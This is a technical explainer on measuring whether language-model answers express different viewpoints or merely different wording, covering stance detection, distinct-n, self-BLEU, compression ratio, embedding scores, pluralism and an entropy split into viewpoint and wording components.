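# Measuring whether a language model expresses different viewpoints or only different wording

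## Viewpoints, wording and the parts of diversity

A large language model asked the same question twenty times will usually produce twenty differently phrased answers. On a contested question, these answers may take several positions or express one position in twenty ways, and measuring how much the wording varies does not distinguish the two cases. The difference matters because many people now ask the same few models the same questions. Earlier research suggests that models write more uniformly than people do. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) cites work in which answers repeat one another both within a model and across model families. The number of views in such text is harder to establish because it depends on what one counts.

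Two invented sets of answers make the problem concrete. Each is a response set, meaning the answers sampled from one or more models to a single question, and the question here is whether a city should ban private cars from its centre. Set A takes one position in four wordings:

- "Yes, private cars should be banned from the centre"
- "Keeping motorists out of downtown is the right policy"
- "I favour closing inner streets to personal vehicles"
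- "A prohibition on driving there makes sense to me"

Set B takes four positions in near-identical wording:

- "The city should ban private cars from the centre"
- "The city should not ban private cars from the centre"
- "The city should tax private cars in the centre"
- "The city should let residents vote on private cars in the centre"

Anyone who reads both sets will see that the disagreement is in Set B. Set A still scores higher on vocabulary, with 33 different words to Set B's 15.

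### What counts as a viewpoint

A viewpoint, or position, is a stance on a contested question that someone could accept or reject, whatever its phrasing. As a rough test, two answers express different viewpoints if a sensible person could accept one and reject the other. Someone who agrees that motorists should stay out of downtown has little reason to object to closing the inner streets to personal vehicles, so Set A contains a single viewpoint. Set B contains more than one, since a shopkeeper may well accept a tax and reject a ban. Positions can be separate and still compatible. A resident can want both the ban and a vote on it, but these are separate positions because other residents want one without the other.

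Computational linguists have long worked on a related task called stance detection. In the usual definition, which *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (2021) quotes, a program receives a text and a target and labels the text as in favour of the target, against it or neither. The same text can get different labels for different targets. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of the tweet "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!", which is in favour of the legalisation of abortion and against the pro-life movement. Three labels are also too few for Set B. If the target is the ban, the answers about a tax and a vote would probably both be labelled "neither", though they propose quite different things.

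Tone is a poor guide to stance. "I'm glad that Donald Trump lost the election", an example from *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024), is positive in tone but hostile to Trump. To measure how much this matters, Mohammad and colleagues collected 4,163 tweets on five targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. At least eight people judged the stance of each tweet, and in a separate round at least five judged whether its language was positive or negative. The researchers then asked how well a program given the correct tone of each tweet could guess its stance, using whichever rule worked better for each target (positive means favour, or positive means against).

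On the test tweets, this ideal program reached an F-score (a standard accuracy measure, here from 0 to 100) of 53.1 averaged over the targets and 57.2 with all targets pooled. Giving every tweet the most common stance for its target scored 40.1 and 65.2, so on the pooled score, using perfect knowledge of tone was less accurate than ignoring the tweets' content. The tweets are old and short, but people assigned the tone labels, so a better tone classifier would not close the gap.

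Topic is no substitute for viewpoint either. All of Set B shares one topic. A text can also take a position without naming its topic. Of the abortion tweets, 67 percent contained none of the words "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice", and three of the four answers in Set A never mention cars.

The number of viewpoints counted in a set of texts depends on how finely positions are divided. Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026), in *How Different, or Different How?*, point out that views can differ in degree (how strongly someone opposes something) and in kind (which aspect of it they oppose). A single scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for" records only degree. They described each of 364 posts on animal hunting from a debating website in two ways: with one score from 1 to 5, and with a separate stance (against, neutral or for) on each of five concepts, such as hunting as an outdoor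 activity. The single score allows five positions, while the five concepts allow 3⁵ = 243, of which 35 occur in the posts.

Whether the finer scheme is better depends on what it is used for. Tarvirdians and colleagues built both schemes into a dialogue system that showed each of 63 participants five viewpoints. Sessions with the concept scheme covered an average of 13.7 of the 15 possible combinations of concept and stance, compared with 11.0 for sessions with the single score. This comparison somewhat favours the concept scheme, because both schemes were scored on concepts that only the concept scheme used. When participants later tried to reconstruct a viewpoint they had read, they got 48.7 percent of its stances right under the concept scheme and 43.9 percent under the single score, a difference that chance could easily produce in a study of this size. A count of positions is therefore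 hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to separate them.

### How models produce answers and how software compares them

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) describe how the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. This random draw is why the same question gets different answers.

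A setting named temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first gives each candidate token *i* a raw score $l_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the temperature *T*, by a formula that the online lesson *Chapter 11 · Sampling* sets out:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}$$

Suppose that after "The city should" only two tokens are possible, "ban" with a score of 2 and "tax" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent. At 0.5 they are 88 and 12 percent, and at 2 they are 62 and 38 percent. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together but never changes which token is more likely.

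The formula applies to every token in the same way, whether or not the token affects the substance of the answer. In Set B, the disagreement depends on the word after "should": "ban", "not", "tax" or "let". In Set A, the answers differ from the first word but take the same position. More randomness can therefore produce many new phrasings before it produces a new position.

Majer and colleagues offer a partial test. They had five models write book reviews and measured how many of the points that human reviewers make about a book appeared at least once in each model's reviews. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 increased the share from 41.4 to 51.9 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and from 71.8 to 76.9 percent for Gemini 2.5. Asking for each review in the voice of a different invented person increased it more, to 65.5 and 97.9 percent, although temperature had the larger effect for two small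 open models. With some recent models, researchers can't change the temperature and can only repeat the question or change the prompt. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same behavior for Claude Sonnet 5.

To compare answers by meaning, researchers mostly use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents a text. A separate model produces it, after training that gives texts with related meanings similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity, which measures whether they point in the same direction:

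$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. The highest possible value is 1.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) makes a common distinction between diversity of form, measured by word counts and sentence patterns, and diversity of content, measured by embeddings. But content here includes topic and tone as well as position, so a high embedding similarity between two texts does not show which of the three they share.

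A cluster is a group of texts whose embeddings lie close together. Majer and colleagues split human reviews of each book into sentences, computed an embedding for each sentence, and ran a clustering program that looks for dense regions and sets aside sentences that belong to none. To check the result, they showed GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and one intruder from another. It identified the intruder in 72 to 95 percent of cases, depending on how hard they made the test, where guessing would give 20 percent. In one of its errors, the cluster was about must-read lists and contained both "Read this book before you die" and a sentence from a reader who could not see why the book was on such lists. GPT-4.1 chose the second sentence as the intruder. That sentence did express a different position from the others, but the program had clustered them by topic.

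The same study also shows that the result depends on what is counted. Besides counting single points, Majer and colleagues clustered whole reviews by the mix of points they contain, which they call a "perspective". Gemini 2.5 with invented personas covered 97.9 percent of the human points but only 33.8 percent of the clusters, while a fresh sample of human reviews covered 97.6 percent of the clusters. Two readers can both discuss the plot and the ending and reach opposite verdicts, so even a mix of points is not quite a viewpoint in the sense used here.

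### Richness, evenness and disparity

Answers sorted into categories can still be diverse in more than one way. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how fields from ecology to energy policy use the word "diversity" and found that it covers three properties, which he calls variety, balance and disparity. Ecologists usually call the first two richness and evenness.

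Richness is the number of different positions in a set, which is one for Set A and four for Set B. Evenness is how equally the answers are spread over those positions. If 97 of a hundred answers favour the ban and the other three positions get one answer each, the set is as rich as one with 25 answers for each position, but far less even. Disparity is how different the positions are from one another. Four answers that propose a ban from 2027, from 2028, on weekdays only and in summer only would match Set B in richness and evenness, but their positions differ less from one another.

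Stirling regards each property as "necessary but insufficient" for diversity. In his example, a community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, so counting species is not enough. Disparity alone is not enough either. An electricity supply that gets 90 percent of its power from one of three very different sources may reasonably seem less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

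The properties also depend on each other. Counting positions requires deciding which differences are large enough to make two answers separate positions, and that is already a judgement about disparity. For example, a ban that exempts delivery vans could count as a fifth position or as a variant of the first. Stirling doubts that there is a single best index for combining the three properties, because every index gives them weights and people can reasonably disagree about the weights. Ecologists have made the most progress in measuring the first two, and many now use Hill numbers, a family of scores with an adjustable weight for rare categories.

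Research on language has no such convention. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 308 papers from 2019 to mid-2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. Of these, 188 measure diversity, and together they use about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Roughly half the measures fit Stirling's scheme. Counts of categories appear in 78 papers and average distances between items in 52. Only three papers measure evenness by itself, and none uses a measure that combines disparity with either of the other properties.

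Papers also use the same metric name for different calculations. "Dist-n" can mean the number of different word sequences or that number divided by the length of the text. Most papers use "Self-BLEU", a score of overlapping word sequences, to compare generated sentences with each other, but at least one uses it to compare them with an outside reference set.

Papers disagree more deeply about the categories into which these measures sort elements. Estève and colleagues found that 119 of the 188 papers took their categories from inside the text, typically words, word sequences or sentence structures. If the categories are different words, Set A has a richness of 33 and Set B has 15, but if they are positions, Set A has 1 and Set B has 4. Both calculations are correct, so when a paper reports "diversity" without naming the category, readers cannot tell which set scored higher. Estève and colleagues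 therefore recommend that every paper state its elements, its categories and its reason for wanting diversity.

### Three kinds of pluralism

It matters why responses vary, because a varied set is not always a good one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things people may want from a model when they ask it to reflect many views.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Under this definition, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a particular perspective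 when asked to.

Suppose that 85 percent of a city's residents favour the ban, that 5 percent hold each of the other three positions in Set B, and that all four positions count as reasonable. Overton pluralism can be measured as the share of reasonable positions that appear in the answers, which requires a reference list of the views people hold. Set A covers a quarter of the list and Set B covers all of it. Distributional pluralism depends on how closely the model's proportions match the residents'. A simple measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the residents' share for each position. Set A, with all its answers for the ban, is 0.15 away from the residents. Set B, with a quarter of its answers on each position, is 0.60 away, so it matches the residents much less closely even though it covers more positions.

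Neither result shows which set is better. Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton pluralism can create false balance by presenting a fringe view as equal to a common one, and that someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Under distributional pluralism, a model repeats popular views most often, even when they are harmful. Distributional pluralism also needs a population to match, and the right choice is unclear for a general assistant with users all over the world.

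Steerable pluralism needs a different experiment, because nobody asked for a particular perspective when the answers in Sets A and B were generated. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use a similar question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and add the condition that the answer should prioritize access for people with limited mobility. They test whether the response explains and follows that priority. When the condition names a group of people, they propose measuring the distance between the model's answers and that group's real answers, both without and with the condition. Steering succeeds only if the condition reduces this distance, because a model can change its answer a great deal and still produce a stereotype.

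## Scores that count repeated words: distinct-n and self-BLEU

Distinct-n and self-BLEU are among the most widely used diversity scores for generated text. Both count how often short sequences of words recur, regardless of what the words mean. They take almost no time to compute for a small response set and don't require a trained model or a list of positions.

### Distinct-n

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words. To calculate distinct-n, a program lists the n-grams in all the answers and divides the number of different ones by the total number:

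$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The score is 1 if no sequence occurs twice, and it approaches 0 when the same few sequences keep recurring.

In the running example (ignoring capitals and punctuation), Set A has 35 words, of which 33 are different because only "the" and "to" occur twice, so its distinct-1 is 33/35 = 0.94. Its 31 pairs of neighbouring words are all different, so its distinct-2 is 31/31 = 1.00. Set B has 15 different words out of 40, so its distinct-1 is 15/40 = 0.38, and 19 different pairs out of 36, so its distinct-2 is 19/36 = 0.53. Set A scores higher on both measures, although it expresses one position and Set B expresses four.

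Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, designed the score for a different problem. Chatbots of the time gave the same safe replies to almost any message. When Li and colleagues trained a standard model on film subtitles, four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 percent of its output. They developed a method that favours replies specific to the message and used distinct-1 and distinct-2 to check whether it worked. On Twitter conversations, distinct-2 rose from 0.107 to 0.270. (They divided the number of different pairs by the number of words, not the number of pairs. On that version Set A scores 0.89 and Set B 0.48.)

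Those replies answered about 2,000 different messages, one reply to each. Different messages require different words, so repetition was a sign of a fault. When all the answers respond to one question, repetition need not be a fault, since people who disagree about private cars all have to mention them.

Even in the original setting, a higher score did not always mean better replies. An older system based on machine translation had a higher distinct-2 (0.351) than the new method, yet human judges who were told to prefer specific replies over generic ones chose the new method's replies. Li and colleagues also tried adding a step to make candidate replies differ from one another, but noted that it increased lexical and not semantic diversity, giving "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" as an example.

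### Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how much of a translation also appears in reference translations. For each sequence length *n* up to a chosen maximum *N*, it takes $p_n$, the share of the translation's n-grams that occur in at least one reference, and combines these shares:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = b \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{1/N}$$

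Here *b* is a penalty that lowers the score of a translation shorter than its references. If the translation repeats a sequence, its occurrences count only up to the largest number of times the sequence appears in any one reference.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, applied this to a set of generated texts by treating each text in turn as the translation and all the others as its references. Self-BLEU is the average of the resulting scores, which *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes as:

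$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s,\, S \setminus \{s\})$$

With *N* = 2, the first answer in Set B scores √(9/9 × 7/8) = 0.94. All nine of its words occur in the other answers, as do seven of its eight pairs (the exception is "should ban"), and no penalty applies because another answer is equally short. The other three answers score 0.84, 0.82 and 0.60, so self-BLEU is 0.80. In Set A, no pair of words occurs twice, so $p_2$ is 0 for every answer and self-BLEU is 0, the most varied result possible. The only answer in Set B that rejects the ban outright still scores 0.84, because "not" adds only one unmatched word and two unmatched pairs.

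Zhu and colleagues wanted to detect mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce text that a second network can't distinguish from real text. In mode collapse, a model repeatedly produces the same text or a small set of very similar ones. The researchers trained several of these networks, and an ordinary language model for comparison, on image captions. With sequences of up to two words, self-BLEU was nearly the same for a model called TextGAN (0.942) and the ordinary model (0.916). With sequences of up to five words, the scores were 0.746 and 0.408. A self-BLEU score therefore means little unless the paper gives *N*, the maximum sequence length.

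Self-BLEU also depends on how many texts are in the set, because more references give each text more chances of a match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that this number is unclear in the original paper, and compares each of 1,000 sentences with the other 999. In Set B, the answer about a tax shares "cars in" and "in the" only with the answer about a vote. Removing the vote answer lowers the tax answer's score from 0.82 to 0.62, although the tax answer's wording and position haven't changed. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of texts, so self-BLEU becomes slow for large collections.

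### Compression ratio

A faster relative uses ordinary file compression. The program gzip shortens a file partly by replacing a string it has already met with a pointer to the earlier copy. It can store "The city should" once for Set B and point back to it three times, whereas Set A offers few such savings. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) joins all the texts into one file and defines the compression ratio as:

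$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

A higher ratio means more repetition. The study compared this ratio with other scores on news summaries by six language models. The ratio correlated moderately to strongly with the other scores based on n-grams but only weakly with self-BLEU, so the ratio and self-BLEU capture partly different kinds of repetition. Self-BLEU is also much slower to compute. The study estimated that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for a collection of about 50,000 instructions.

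### Why longer texts score lower

Distinct-n falls as a text grows, even if the source of the words stays the same, because every additional word increases the total but only new words increase the number of different words. Psychologists found this problem decades ago when they used the ratio of different words to total words to study the speech of children with communication disorders.

The effect is easy to calculate for an idealised source that picks each word at random from a vocabulary of *V* equally likely words. After *C* words, the expected number of different words is:

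$$V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]$$

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the expected distinct-1 is about 0.95 for a text of 100 words, 0.63 for 1,000 words and 0.10 for 10,000 words. The score also falls when researchers collect more answers. If a model gives each of the four answers in Set B twice, distinct-1 halves from 0.38 to 0.19, while the positions and the share of answers taking each one stay the same.

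Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed dividing the number of different words by this expected number instead of by the total. They tested the correction by asking crowdworkers to rate the diversity of groups of 15 replies from ten dialogue systems. The rank correlation between the score and the ratings (1 means the same order, 0 no relationship) rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday dialogues, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. Ten systems is a small sample for this comparison. The corrected score also still fell with length on Twitter data, possibly because the length limit leads people to pack more into each post.

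The correction doesn't change the scores in the running example. With the vocabulary of 30,522 word pieces that Liu and colleagues used in their simulation, a random source would hardly ever repeat itself within 40 words, so Set A still scores 0.94 and Set B 0.38. Correcting for length does not solve the separate problem of position.

A compression ratio also depends on text length. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, whole news articles had a ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles had a ratio of 2.37. StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries, appeared the most repetitive at 2.72. After the researchers cut all summaries of an article to the length of the shortest, Llama-2 had the highest ratio instead. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with length. Cutting texts is a crude remedy, and it is risky for opinions because an answer that weighs both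 sides may not state its position until the last sentence. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, avoided cutting by randomly sampling 40,000 n-grams from each model's output.

### Tests that separate wording from content

To find out what affects a diversity score, researchers need sets of texts whose diversity they control. Tevet and Berant built such sets in two ways in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), for three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt.

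In the temperature test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at a hundred temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. A good measure of the kind of diversity that temperature affects should rise with temperature. In the content test, each human worker wrote five responses that were as different as possible in content and structure, then picked one and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning. This produced, for each task, 100 sets with varied content and 100 with only varied wording. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a reworded set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

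Tevet and Berant then calculated each score's rank correlation with the temperature or the type of set. They averaged distinct-n over sequences of one to five words. Separate workers rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5.

| Test and score | Story ending | Reddit reply | Three-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Temperature, human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
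| Content, distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Content, human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n followed temperature more closely than people did, but people were much better at noticing a difference in content. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. Instead of self-BLEU, they tested a similar score that compares the n-grams of two responses at a time. It did about as poorly as distinct-n on content (0.56, 0.33 and 0.36). The models in the temperature test are long out of date, but the content test is less dated because people wrote all of its texts.

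Distinct-n still correlates positively with content. Tevet and Berant suggest this is because content can almost never vary without form also varying, though form can easily vary without content. To remove this overlap, they selected 3,000 sets across which distinct-n had no correlation with content. Among the Reddit replies in this selection, human ratings still correlated with content at about 0.7. Contested questions are probably harder for distinct-n than the original test was, because adding "not" can reverse a position without changing any other word.

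Comparisons of whole models also show that wording can vary more while meaning varies less. Guo and colleagues had six models perform five tasks, from continuing Wikipedia articles to writing stories, and found a correlation of −0.14 between distinct-n, averaged over sequences of one to three words, and the average distance between sentence embeddings. On the story task, versions of the models trained to follow instructions had more varied wording than versions without this training, but their embeddings were closer together. Anyone who used distinct-n to check whether the training had narrowed the range of content would have concluded that it had widened it. Embedding distance does not measure the position a text takes either, so the result shows only that varied wording is a poor guide to varied meaning.

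### The commonsense test of 2025

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested twelve scores on sets of four sentences. Each sentence had to combine the same few everyday concepts, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", into a plausible scene. Three language models wrote the original sets. The researchers reduced the diversity of some sets by replacing sentences with paraphrases of others, and lowered the quality of other sets by asking for nonsense, shuffling the nouns or shuffling all the words.

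For sets of four sentences by GPT-4 Turbo, self-BLEU averaged 0.20, using sequences of up to three words. (Zhang and colleagues report 1 minus self-BLEU. The values here are converted back to self-BLEU, so lower means more varied.) Replacing one of the four sentences with a paraphrase of another raised the average to 0.27. Sets of two sentences and a paraphrase of each had 0.36, and sets with three versions of one sentence plus one other sentence had 0.37. Self-BLEU correctly rose as the number of meanings fell, since a paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words. But shuffling the words of the original sentences lowered it to 0.03, about as large a change as going from four meanings to two.

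Distinct-4 fell only from 0.93 for the original sets to 0.91 for two sentences with a paraphrase of each. A score based on the distance from each sentence's embedding to its nearest neighbour fell from 0.20 to 0.03 over the same change.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each score agreed with GPT-4o on which of two sets was more diverse, where guessing would agree 50 percent of the time. On the GPT-4 Turbo sets, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o in 48.4 percent of pairs, distinct-4 in 64.0 percent and the best embedding-based score in 80.7 percent. Self-BLEU agreed in 73.5 percent of pairs of well-formed sets but in only 27.6 percent of pairs of spoiled sets, because it rated scrambled text as more diverse.

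The result for well-formed sets matters more for current models, which rarely produce incoherent text. On those sets, the best embedding-based score reached 80.2 percent, so the gap is much smaller than in the overall figures. On another task, explaining why a statement makes no sense, self-BLEU and the best embedding-based score both reached about 77 percent.

However, GPT-4o's ratings are an imperfect standard. Five trained annotators agreed with its choice in 80.6 percent of 70 pairs on average, and agreed only moderately with one another. GPT-4o was also given a definition of diversity that included low overlap in wording, which may have favored the word-based scores. Zhang and colleagues left out pairs that GPT-4o rated nearly equal, so only the easier comparisons remained.

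### Counting ideas by hand

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to counting positions. It compares explanations for puzzling observations, such as stars disappearing one by one from the night sky, from five sources: people working alone, GPT-5.4 alone, a mixture of ten other models playing different characters, people who wrote their own answers after seeing ideas from GPT-5.4, and people who did so after seeing ideas from the mixture.

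Nguyen and colleagues drew 20 answers from each source to each of two questions, which made ten batches. Three annotators who did not know the sources grouped the answers in each batch that had the same or a very similar hypothesis. The researchers used the average number of groups as the human measure of diversity and compared it with distinct-2 and the Vendi score, which estimates the number of different items in a set from the similarity of their embeddings.

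| Source of the answers | Groups found by people | Vendi score | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 7.50 | 6.06 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 1.83 | 1.82 | 0.44 |
| Mixture of models alone | 7.17 | 5.46 | 0.91 |
| People with ideas from GPT-5.4 | 7.67 | 5.72 | 0.86 |
| People with ideas from the mixture | 8.50 | 6.62 | 0.89 |

Across the ten batches, the number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the Vendi score and 0.39 with distinct-2. With so few batches, 0.39 is compatible with no relationship. In the table, distinct-2 clearly distinguishes GPT-5.4 alone, whose 20 answers contained fewer than two different hypotheses on average, from the other four sources. Among those four, distinct-2 varies only between 0.86 and 0.91, and the source with the fewest groups has the highest value.

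These answers were hypotheses, and different hypotheses usually need different nouns. Counting words is enough to distinguish "aliens" from "a massive cloud". But opposite answers to a policy question can share nearly all their words, so the Vendi score's high correlation may not hold for them.

### Where counting words still helps

GPT-5.4's low score illustrates one good use of these measures. A model that keeps repeating an idea often repeats its phrasing too. In the main part of the same study, where a different model answered the question about the stars, three sample answers all involved dark matter, described as a "sheet" in two and a "wave" in the third. Distinct-n or a compression ratio can flag this kind of collapse with little computation. Someone then has to read the answers, because either measure would also flag Set B.

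The scores also work well for finding canned phrases, because these are a matter of wording. The software released with *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* highlights exact phrases that recur across documents. It can also replace each word with its part of speech before looking for repetition, which reveals sentence templates filled with different words. The paper recommends reporting the compression ratio, self-BLEU and a count of repeated four-word sequences together, always with the length of the texts.

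One of its examples uses texts that people wrote alone or with help from a language model. The average length was between 370 and 375 words in each condition. The compression ratio was 2.90 for people working alone, 2.94 with GPT-3 and 3.06 with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. The differences are small, but the three conditions rank in the same order on the other scores. These scores are evidence that the writers' phrasing became more alike, but they don't show whether the writers' opinions did.

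Word counts can measure positions if the answer format prevents paraphrase. Suppose a prompt makes the model answer with one of the words "ban", "allow", "tax" and "vote". Each word then stands for one position, and the number of different words is the number of positions. Distinct-1 would still be misleading, because here it divides that number by the number of answers. If all four words appear, a hundred answers would score 0.04 and four answers would score 1.

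With free text, the number of different texts is only an upper limit on the number of positions. This holds if each answer takes only one position, because answers that repeat each other word for word take the same position. The limit is informative when many answers are verbatim repeats. For example, a hundred answers made up of three different texts contain at most three positions. For Set A the limit is four, but the true number is one.

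## What entropy measures, token by token and answer by answer

The number of different texts in a response set limits how many positions the set can contain, but it doesn't reflect how often a model produces each text. Entropy takes these frequencies into account. It measures how uncertain an outcome is, and its value depends on whether the outcome is the next token, the whole answer or the position the answer takes.

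For outcomes *x* with probabilities *p*(*x*), Shannon entropy is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The quantity $-\log_2 p(x)$ is the surprise of an outcome, measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits. Entropy is the average surprise. *Meaning to Form* (2019) describes it as the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to represent an outcome. A model that always takes the same position has an entropy of 0 over positions, and a model that takes four positions equally often has 2 bits. If 97 percent of the answers favour the ban on private cars and the other three positions get 1 percent each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

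Entropy over positions is easy to calculate when the prompt allows only fixed answers. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a study of social simulations built from language models, lists policy questions with two permitted answers. On whether the government should implement a universal basic income, 52.87 percent of the answers were "yes" and 47.13 percent were "no". The entropy of that split is 0.9976 bits, out of a maximum of 1. Free text has no position labels, so researchers often calculate the entropy of the tokens or the texts instead.

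### Token entropy and response entropy

A model's probabilities for the next token have an entropy. In the earlier example where only "ban" and "tax" can follow "The city should", it is 0.84 bits at a temperature of 1, 0.53 at 0.5 and 0.96 at 2. Token entropy is the average over the *T* steps of an answer, which Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, write for a question *q* as:

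$$H_{\text{tok}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(X_t \mid x_{<t},\, q)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) uses "token entropy" for a different quantity, calculated from how often each token occurs within a finished text, which measures repetition and not the model's uncertainty.

Response entropy treats each complete answer *y* as one outcome:

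$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprise of an answer is the sum of the surprises of its tokens. Averaged over all possible answers, this gives a result that Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove for answers of any length:

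$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(X_t \mid x_{<t},\, q)\right]$$

Response entropy is therefore the expected sum, over a whole answer, of the same per-token entropies that token entropy averages. The end-of-answer marker counts as a token, so the sum includes uncertainty about when the model will stop.

For example, a model might choose evenly between "ban" and "tax", then always write "cars" after "ban" but choose evenly between "cars" and "vehicles" after "tax". The first step has 1 bit of entropy. The second has none after "ban" and 1 bit after "tax", so it adds an average of 0.5 bits, for a total of 1.5. Calculating entropy over whole answers gives the same total, because "ban cars" has a probability of 1/2 and the two tax answers have 1/4 each.

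Neither token entropy nor response entropy depends on whether a token changes the answer's position or only its wording. Suppose a model writes answers of 100 tokens, of which 99 never vary and one is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Its token entropy is 1/100 = 0.01 bits and its response entropy is 1 bit, yet its answers take two opposite positions. Another model always says yes but has half a bit of synonym choice at each of its 100 tokens, roughly what two synonyms with probabilities of 89 and 11 percent would give. Its token entropy is 0.5 bits and its response entropy is 50 bits, both 50 times higher than the first model's, even though it takes only one position.

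Length affects the two measures differently. If the yes-or-no model adds 100 tokens of fixed boilerplate, its token entropy halves and its response entropy stays the same. If the synonym model doubles the length of its answers in its usual style, its token entropy stays the same and its response entropy doubles. Neither change affects the positions the models express. This matters when comparing versions of a model, because models trained to follow instructions often write longer answers than their base models, as Cheng and colleagues note.

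### Separating position from wording

Let *V* be the position that an answer *Y* takes. The chain rule of entropy splits the joint uncertainty about the two in either order:

$$H(Y,V) = H(Y) + H(V \mid Y) = H(V) + H(Y \mid V)$$

The term $H(Y \mid V)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the position is known, averaged over the positions according to their frequency. If each answer takes exactly one position, anyone who has read the answer knows the position, so $H(V \mid Y)$ is 0. This leaves:

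$$H(Y) = H(V) + H(Y \mid V)$$

Response entropy is viewpoint entropy plus wording entropy. "Wording" is a loose name, because wording entropy covers everything in the answer except the position, including reasons, examples and tone.

The tiny model's 1.5 bits consist of 1 bit for the choice between a ban and a tax and 0.5 bits for the choice between "cars" and "vehicles". The table breaks down entropy in the same way for the two 100-token models and for two other cases in which all the answers are equally likely.

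| Answers | Response entropy | Viewpoint entropy | Wording entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens with one yes-or-no choice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 tokens with half a bit of synonyms each | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One position in 64 wordings | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Four positions in two wordings each | 3 | 2 | 1 |

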